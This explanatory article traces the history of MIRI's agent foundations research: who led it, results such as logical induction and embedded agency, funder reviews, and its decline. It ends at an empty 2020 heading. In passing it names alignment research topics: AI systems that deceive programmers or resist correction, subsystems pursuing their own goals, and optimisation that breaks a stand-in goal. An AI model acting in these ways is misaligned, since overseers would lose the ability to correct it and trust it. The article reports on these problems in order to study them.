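# Who led MIRI's agent foundations research and why it wound down

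## The programme and the people who led it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than people. Its agent foundations programme was mathematical research into how an idealised machine ought to reason, make decisions and judge which other machines to trust. The research was meant to help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI set out the agenda in 2014 and, at the end of June 2024, parted with the team that worked on it. In 2017 it also began a separate and mostly unpublished engineering programme, which is easy to confuse with agent foundations.

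No single person led MIRI's agent foundations research from start to finish. Over the years, different people came to choose the problems, prove the theorems and decide whether MIRI should keep funding the work.

### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute, and under that name it did research, taught rationality courses and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In April 2013 it announced that only the research remained, and that it would shift effort from public outreach to the mathematics of "Friendly AI" (MIRI 2013). This was its term at the time for an AI that keeps improving itself while retaining humane values.

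Some of the reasons were practical. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had started doing outreach, with more prestige than MIRI had. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy because very few people had the background for it, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without having a view on AI risk. MIRI mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours. The remaining reason was Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who in MIRI's judgement had done more than anyone else on the technical side of the subject. For most of its length, MIRI's *2013 in Review* defines Friendly AI research as whatever Yudkowsky thinks of as Friendly AI research.

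A problem that Yudkowsky was writing up that spring illustrates the mathematics involved. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is trying to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in general, the machine has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. So the machine cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does, even though nothing seems to be wrong with the successor. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It is part of a wider question, called tiling agents, of when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve chosen properties.

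MIRI was in no hurry to hire, partly because money was somewhat tight but mainly because it did not yet know how best to produce this kind of research. Small workshops with varied formats and participants were a quick and cheap way to find out, at about $5,000 each. Two workshop participants from 2013, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, became MIRI's first full-time hires for this research. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, announced them at a party in March 2014 and told the guests to mark the date as the one on which MIRI started building its Friendly AI team (Muehlhauser 2014, *One medical expansion of MIRI*).

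### The 2014 agenda

The agenda first came out as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" and got its present name in 2016. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argue that designers need a formal account of why such a system should behave well, in addition to testing it, because it may meet situations that no test covered.

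Their model for such an account is computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe once argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but the description made it clear what a practical chess program is trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for general intelligence, and they divided the work into six topics:

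- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world, and pursue goals in it, when the agent is itself a part of that world.
- Decision theory: what an ideal procedure for choosing between actions looks like.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, including its own successors.
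- Error tolerance: how to build an agent that does not deceive its programmers or resist correction when they have made a mistake.
- Value specification: how a system could learn what to value, given that nobody can write down "beneficial behaviour" in full.

Soares and Fallenstein deliberately left many problems off the list. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately and that few others were studying. They also wanted results that would help specifically with alignment, rather than with making AI more capable, and they avoided any task that people could safely leave to a later AI system. They left out program verification, for instance, because it already had an active research community, even though it matters a great deal for safety.

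The first topic shows why they thought the existing theory fell short. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of learning, a learner sees one bit of data at a time and must predict the next. It treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This works well in theory, but the learner sits outside the environment and is, in effect, bigger than it, whereas a real machine runs inside the world it is trying to predict.

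The problem is harder when the machine has to pursue a goal. For example, its task might be to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. But its best model of the world might be a quantum-mechanical one in which nothing corresponds neatly to an atom, and someone would then have to specify how to identify diamond in that model. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued this goal.

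### Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky

Three people drafted the agenda, though only two are named on it. In October 2016, in another question session that MIRI held on the same forum, Soares said that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers (MIRI, 2016). MIRI lists Soares as the primary author. He was a software engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) recalled writing a dozen papers in his first year or so, six of them for the agenda.

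On June 1, 2015, Soares replaced Muehlhauser as executive director. Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *June 2015 Newsletter* that the board backed the choice unanimously. The new job took Soares away from the mathematics. When a forum user asked what would change, he said he would think a lot more about global coordination and dealings with academics, and a lot less about specific problems. He still published a yearly forecast of MIRI's progress on each research topic. By April 2017 he had handed staff management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, partly to get back to research. He continued to set the organisation's strategy, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

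Fallenstein stayed in research, working on logical uncertainty and on theorem-proving systems that can reason about themselves. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes a result that Fallenstein presented that year with Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Jan Leike of the Oxford institute. The result solved an old problem in game theory by giving players prior beliefs that allow for the strategies the other players actually use.

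### Taylor and the second agenda

Taylor started at MIRI in August 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant also joined that year, as MIRI confirmed in the 2016 question session. The larger team soon had more than one idea of what to work on.

In July 2016 MIRI produced a second agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, surveyed eight problems. It was for the case where advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of the machine learning of the time, whereas the 2014 agenda took no strong view on when or how advanced AI would arrive.

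MIRI's announcement of the agenda gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must work out whether to cook the cat. One of the eight problems is how to get the robot to notice that its training didn't establish whether cats are food, so that it stops and asks. Another is how to teach it a concept of food cautious enough to exclude the cat. Others concern side effects, systems that stop once they have done a task well enough, and removing incentives to manipulate people. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the staff would from then on split their time about equally between this agenda and the 2014 one.

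In the October 2016 session, Soares attributed this to new researchers with their own views, including some real differences of intuition, and not to a change of strategy. He described Taylor as "now leading a new research program". This is about as close as MIRI's public statements came to naming any researcher as the leader of a line of work, and her programme was not agent foundations. Someone in the same session asked Taylor why an organisation that claimed to do neglected research was moving into machine learning. She replied that her particular topics were still neglected, and that if advanced AI came soon, there would be less safety research of any kind to rely on.

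The machine learning agenda did not last long. By April 2017 Taylor was working with Garrabrant and a new colleague, Sam Eisenstat, on a different question, whether reasoning procedures like Solomonoff's could produce misaligned "subagents" inside a system. MIRI thought this problem was closest to the world-models part of the 2014 agenda. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported a reduced focus on the machine learning agenda, whose problems had turned out "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research. The researchers working on it had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

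Neither MIRI nor Taylor's Alignment Forum profile, where she calls herself a former research fellow, gives a date for her departure. But in its review, MIRI attributes the largest gap between its planned and actual spending in 2017 to the researchers' moving on, which suggests that they left the payroll and did not just change projects. Taylor therefore very likely left between late April and December 2017. According to the entry on *Agent foundations* in a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the agenda when Taylor and LaVictoire left. This is a weaker source than MIRI's review, and in any case the problems did not disappear. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) placed most of them under "robust delegation", one of four headings in a new division of the agent foundations work.

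### Garrabrant and the later team

That new division was Garrabrant's. He has a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA and is the primary author of "Logical Induction" (2016), which gives a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements and improving them over time. Bourgon said in the 2016 session that the idea came to Garrabrant on his walk to work. The result mattered a lot to MIRI's confidence in the programme. In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of them within five years. A year later he credited Garrabrant with serious progress on two of them, maybe three.

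Garrabrant's four headings were decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Decision theory was unchanged from 2014. Embedded world-models included logical uncertainty and the question of learning from inside the world. Robust delegation covered most of the work on smarter successors, error tolerance and values, because all of these concern whether one agent can trust another to act for it. Subsystem alignment was new and dealt with the risk that parts of a system pursue goals of their own.

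In March 2018 Garrabrant, who was behind the programme's best-known theorem, also took over the yearly forecasts from Soares. This made him the person who described the programme's direction in public, because the forecasts give a rough sense of where researchers' attention will go in the coming year and how hopeful MIRI is about each topic (*2018 research plans and predictions*, 2018). Later that year he and Abram Demski finished "Embedded Agency", a series of posts about agents that are part of their environment, and MIRI made it the new core introduction to the research (*November 2018 Newsletter*, 2018). In 2020 MIRI (2020) counted his "Cartesian Frames" among its most interesting public work of the year.

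Demski had agreed to join by October 2016, while finishing a doctorate in computer science, and MIRI counts him among its 2017 hires. Eisenstat, who had studied mathematical logic at the University of Waterloo and then worked at Google, started in April 2017. MIRI (2017) listed three of his earlier results on reasoning and decisions. He later solved a version of the tiling problem for agents with logical uncertainty. In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI called this perhaps its most significant public result of the year on robust delegation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-wrote "Logical Induction" as a research associate and became a full-time researcher in June 2017, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley.

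Critch and LaVictoire were on the earlier team. LaVictoire had worked on using Löb's theorem to get programs to cooperate when they can read each other's code. Critch extended the theorem to reasoners with limited computing resources and used it to derive a more robust condition for cooperation. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his paper on this a year late.

### Titles and money

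Nobody seems to have held a formal title as head of the agent foundations team, and MIRI's hiring notices and reviews mention no such post. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Fallenstein together as research staff. This version already has Bourgon as chief executive, so it dates from mid-2023 or later, but some of the biographies look much older, which makes the list poor evidence of who was still there. The person with a management title over research staff was Lisa Thiergart, who joined as research manager in 2023 and had a background in machine learning.

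MIRI's senior leaders kept control of the money. When MIRI reshuffled its leadership in 2023, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising. MIRI said the board responded by giving each of them a separate research budget, on top of what the organisation funded as a whole. MIRI announced no such budget for Garrabrant.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team, and it named only Garrabrant among the members. It did not explain what sponsorship involved, or whether the team's salaries came from the two men's own budgets or from general funds. Either way, the team's place at MIRI depended heavily on Soares and Yudkowsky, who had helped to write its first agenda but by 2024 no longer expected this kind of work to succeed in time.

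## What the researchers produced

### Logical induction

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about the world, but not for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can't be that sure, and would sensibly give it a probability of 10 percent.

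*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and improve them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market with shares in every statement of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents stands for a probability of 60 percent. The prices change from day to day, while a slow "deductive process" publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for prices to be sensible long before the proofs arrive.

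The traders in this market are computer programs. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to compute their orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. To test for this, the trader's holdings are valued each day in every way consistent with the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

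Suppose a simple program writes out one theorem a day, the proofs arrive much later, and the market always prices the day's theorem at $0.60. A trader buys one share and waits. When the proof arrives, the share is worth $1, so the trader has gained $0.40. It then buys a share in the latest theorem and waits again. After 100 rounds it is up $40. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it can never be down more than $0.60. Prices that stayed at $0.60 would therefore fail the criterion. The same argument rules out prices that keep dropping below any fixed level under $1, so the price of the day's theorem has to approach $1.

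Suppose instead that a trader buys a share every day without waiting, and the proofs of the first four theorems arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. By day 1,000, it has spent $600, and only four of its shares are certain to pay. Based on the theorems published so far, it could be down $596. Because this possible loss keeps growing, the trader doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though all its shares will eventually pay.

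Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones. If the far digits of π have no pattern that an efficient method can predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

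The paper's main theorem is that, for any deductive process, a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion, even though there are infinitely many efficient traders and all of them can react to the prices. The program works through a list of all efficient traders, taking one more into account each day. It tries each trader with a range of budgets, scales down any trade that would exceed the budget, and combines the results into one big trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the big trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain therefore stays below $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so none of them can.

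The search succeeds only because traders have to react smoothly to prices. For the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave no price at which the market could settle. But a trader that has to move gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. This also lets the method assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without the usual paradoxes.

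Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties one might want from a method like this. They designed theirs to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics.

The method is not practical, though. MIRI called it "computable (though inefficient)" when it announced the paper, and the paper describes the running time as "abysmal". Users also cannot direct the program's effort towards a particular conjecture.

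Slow convergence is a problem for any method that meets the criterion. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a day after which the price stays above that level. Someone could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for the price to be below one of the levels after the day given for it. One of the two would eventually happen. But no program can decide in general what is provable, so there is no such formula.

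Garrabrant and colleagues compared their work to Solomonoff's model of learning, which is even less practical because no computer can run it. Its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones is now common in machine learning. The researchers hoped that logical induction would eventually lead to useful methods in the same way.

### Agents inside their world

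A real machine cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, and this is only one of the ways it differs from the ideal reasoners of theory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the wider problem by contrasting two characters. The paper is a lightly rewritten version of their 2018 posts, and they substantially updated both versions in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page.

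"Embedded Agency" contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she has no controller, and her choices are facts about that world like any others. The world is too big to fit in her head. She can change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

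Alexei is already well understood in theory through Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs possible environments as Solomonoff's learner does and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it is always bigger than its world. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei. They thought an approximation of AIXI wouldn't be enough for her, because she faces some problems that AIXI never does.

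"Embedded Agency" sorts the problems it describes under Garrabrant's four headings from 2017 (decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment) and treats all four as aspects of one problem. In decision theory, the puzzle is what it means for Emmy, the paper's example agent, to choose when she is part of the world and will in fact take only one action.

### The five-and-ten problem

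Their main example from decision theory looks trivial. An agent whose only goal is money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its world, and the world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

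This may not be safe, even though taking the $10 pays more, because of the statement P: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent searches for long enough to find it.
2. According to P, $5 is the better payout, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took the $5 and got $5.
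4. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, which means that it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So P has a proof.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

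Löb's theorem also stops a machine from approving a successor that reasons as well as it does, because the machine cannot trust its own proofs. In this case, the agent can prove that P would be true if it were provable, and by the theorem it can then prove P. Every step is valid, and more thinking doesn't help, because the agent's bad choice makes its reason for the choice true.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If the agent looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest one. Making the agent uncertain about its situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it is facing this problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. The agent could also be made to try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict, to learn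 what each one leads to. This often helps, but an action taken regularly can have different results from the same action taken occasionally at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, but would recognize an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody can yet say precisely what it means for someone who is part of the world to ask "what would happen if I did something else?" People have no trouble taking the $10, and the two researchers weren't predicting that advanced machines would struggle to.

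The question gets harder when the world contains copies of the agent or good predictors of it. For such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. Suppose that two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1 million each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends defecting, because this brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the other person does. Both then leave with $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning must lead to the same choice in both rooms. It also recommends taking only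 the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1 million in that box if she expected the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The decision theorist James Joyce had argued in 1999 that leaving the $1,000 is irrational, since it cannot change what is in the closed box, and that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice, however the player arrives at it, and that anyone is free to make that choice. They agree that paying people for following a particular theory would be unfair. Their reply therefore depends on telling fair problems from unfair ones, and they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness.

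### World-models, successors and parts

Emmy can't represent the world the way an ideal learner does. Ideal learners start with every possible world in mind and rule out the ones that don't fit what they see. Emmy can't hold even one complete world in her head, so the true one is never among her hypotheses. She may still predict almost as well as her best hypothesis, but many of the usual guarantees fail, and her probabilities might swing back and forth forever. She might even know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as "an early attempt" at a theory of learning that includes uncertainty about mathematics.

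An agent's beliefs are part of the world and can change it. If builders see a map of an unfinished road and deliberately build the road differently, no map can be accurate. One solution is to allow random answers, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano did in 2015 with a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. It lets agents reason about one another without contradiction, but the agents need unlimited computing power.

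Robust delegation covers both people trying to build a machine that helps them and an agent trying to trust its future self. Someone planning a drive to a new city chooses the route and leaves the details to their future self. An agent has to trust a more capable successor in the same way, without predicting exactly what it will do. This can go wrong in two ways. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts all of its own proofs runs into Löb's theorem and becomes inconsistent. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason can put off a task forever, because it always expects to do it later.

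The successor also needs a goal, and people can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a stand-in. Optimising a stand-in tends to break its correlation with the real goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays worse than its height suggests. Harder optimisation can do more damage, by reaching extreme cases where the stand-in no longer tracks the goal, or by giving others a reason to manipulate it.

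One partial remedy is Taylor's "quantilizer", from 2015, which optimises only up to a point. It takes a range of actions that people consider safe on the whole and picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent. If the stand-in overrates actions in that range by at most c on average, it overrates a choice from the best fraction f by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.02 and f = 0.01, the limit is 2. A smaller f gives apparently better results but a higher risk. Somebody still has to supply the safe range, and nothing in the design ensures that any successors a quantilizer builds will be limited in the same way.

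Subsystem alignment is the same problem within a single agent. A machine that builds houses might create, deliberately or by accident, a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. A powerful search for programs that solve a problem can find a program with its own goal, which may only resemble the goal of the search. Demski and Garrabrant point to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

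Testing can't fully rule this out. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 even once would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The number of 1s a tester would have to see before trusting every program of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length.

Garrabrant then looked for mathematics that assumes less about where an agent ends and how its world is divided up. His Cartesian frames (2020) describe a situation as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. One can then draw the line between agent and environment in different places and compare the results. His finite factored sets (2021) break a set of possible worlds into independent factors. They offer a way to infer from probabilities which things come before others, without starting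 from a causal diagram.

### What the results were for

Nate Soares, in a 2018 update on MIRI's research, called the purpose of this work deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The work is not a design for a safe AI system, and the researchers did not intend it as one; Soares said that solving these problems would not directly show anyone how to build an aligned system. His example of deconfusion was infinity. When he was ten, he wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", and his thoughts were muddled, as were those of the best mathematicians in 1700. By the time he was twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

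Soares thought logical induction gave at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer to how such reasoning works. Demski and Garrabrant likewise compared their work to science rather than engineering. They worried that the developers of a future system would be using mistaken ideas of what an agent is and would have to rely on trial and error. They did not expect the system to fail because it was bad at imagining alternatives.

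The case for the programme depended heavily on the concept of deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the update, said that without it most of MIRI's efforts would have seemed "inane" to her. She said MIRI had been very excited about logical induction, which involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. With the concept in mind, she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem.

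## How the research lost its place at MIRI, 2016 to early 2024

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's most important potential funders, was harder to convince than Salamon. It was a grantmaker run jointly by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and in 2016 it was deciding how much to give MIRI. It had always found MIRI's work difficult to judge because few outsiders had the right background, so it organised a review of the mathematics.

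MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written results, as did one or two of eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. The programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

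Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research the funder could support. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. In Open Philanthropy's rough summary, a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

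The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They implemented a way for a formal logic to trust proofs from a slightly weaker version of itself, which can trust a weaker version still, down to any depth chosen in advance. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer calls this an important milestone and guesses that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But the two advisers who read the paper doubted that it mattered for safety. One expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. The other thought people would probably train systems to reason well and then have to learn from experience how reliable they were.

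Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made a grant despite its doubts partly because MIRI had worked on the subject for years when almost nobody else did, so the doubts might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

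### Soares's reply

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, Soares told readers that the reviews were generally negative and that he found the criticisms reasonable. The reviews were also roughly what he had expected. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts he had sent to Open Philanthropy beforehand. For one of the papers on logical uncertainty, he gave a 20 percent chance of a good review from an outsider and a 60 percent chance of a "meh."

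His main defence was that two of the unimpressive papers mattered only in combination. One gave a method that respects logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave one that learns from patterns, such as the digits of π appearing about equally often. The simplest ways to do these two things were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, which none of the outside reviewers had seen.

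Soares also answered the adviser who expected AI systems to run on rules of thumb. He wrote that a rule of thumb approximates something, and if that thing wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to want some theory of reasoning, but a weaker reason to want MIRI's in particular, because nobody knew whether future systems would approximate anything like it.

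Neither side expected people to have, by default, a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Soares believed that aligning a system without that understanding would be very hard, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In MIRI's October 2016 question session, he said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard alignment would be without that understanding. Both saw this disagreement as a central reason they worked on different things, although Soares thought some of the other advisers did not see it as decisive.

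One adviser's example of good research in the area was a recent fix for Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Q-learning is a popular way of training systems through rewards. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning field to do it without MIRI's help.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That year, the head of its technical safety work estimated about a 10 percent chance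 that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI. He thought training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 alone, so outside doubts did not leave MIRI short of money. The research lost its place mainly because MIRI's own leaders changed their minds.

### MIRI's own scores

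Soares and Garrabrant rated MIRI's progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI published the scores in March 2018, converted to Garrabrant's new headings:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 |

The scores reflect each year's most important results, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. The drop from 5 to 2 in world-models, which include logical uncertainty, probably means that no result in 2017 was comparable to logical induction. Soares had forecast a score of 2. The scores leave out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon.

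The older, narrower categories of error tolerance (building an agent that accepts correction) and value specification (getting it to learn what to value) never scored above 2 in any of the three years. These two topics were the most directly about making a machine do what people want, and the researchers thought they had made little progress on them.

### The 2017 engineering programme

By the time these scores came out, MIRI had a second line of research. It grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started on a predecessor in about 2015. Soares described it only in outline in his 2018 update.

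Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. Nobody designs the network's inner workings, and they are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it ran experiments on particular alignment problems. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

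The goal was still deconfusion. Soares said that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either. But the new programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up agent foundations by hiring a rare kind of mathematician. This mattered a lot because MIRI had more money than before and believed it needed to move quickly.

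Soares wrote in 2018 that embedded agency was still a major focus and that the two programmes ran in parallel. But in a later account of its history, MIRI described agent foundations as a focus from 2013 and the engineering programme as its primary focus from 2017 to 2020. Agent foundations had therefore stopped being MIRI's primary focus about seven years before MIRI parted with the team. The three people who drafted its agenda had also turned much of their attention elsewhere. Soares found a solution to the original tiling agents problem while working mainly on the new research.

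### Nondisclosed by default

In 2018 MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", it kept results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Part of the reason was a fear that a better understanding of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photo by itself, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. He accepted that the danger was smaller if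 advanced AI was already close, since new theory would have little time to influence it, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

Other reasons concerned speed. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining the work to outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's research to the hundreds of notebook pages in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations.

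MIRI listed the costs too:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to judge how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would benefit less from MIRI's ideas.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to offset some of the damage to hiring and wasn't very worried about the loss to other researchers. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the remaining drawbacks in full.

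MIRI (2020) said that the policy covered most of its other research as well as the engineering programme, and that what it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole. The published work from these years therefore shows only part of what the agent foundations researchers were doing, and outsiders who doubted the agenda saw less research that might have changed their minds.

### What failed in 2020

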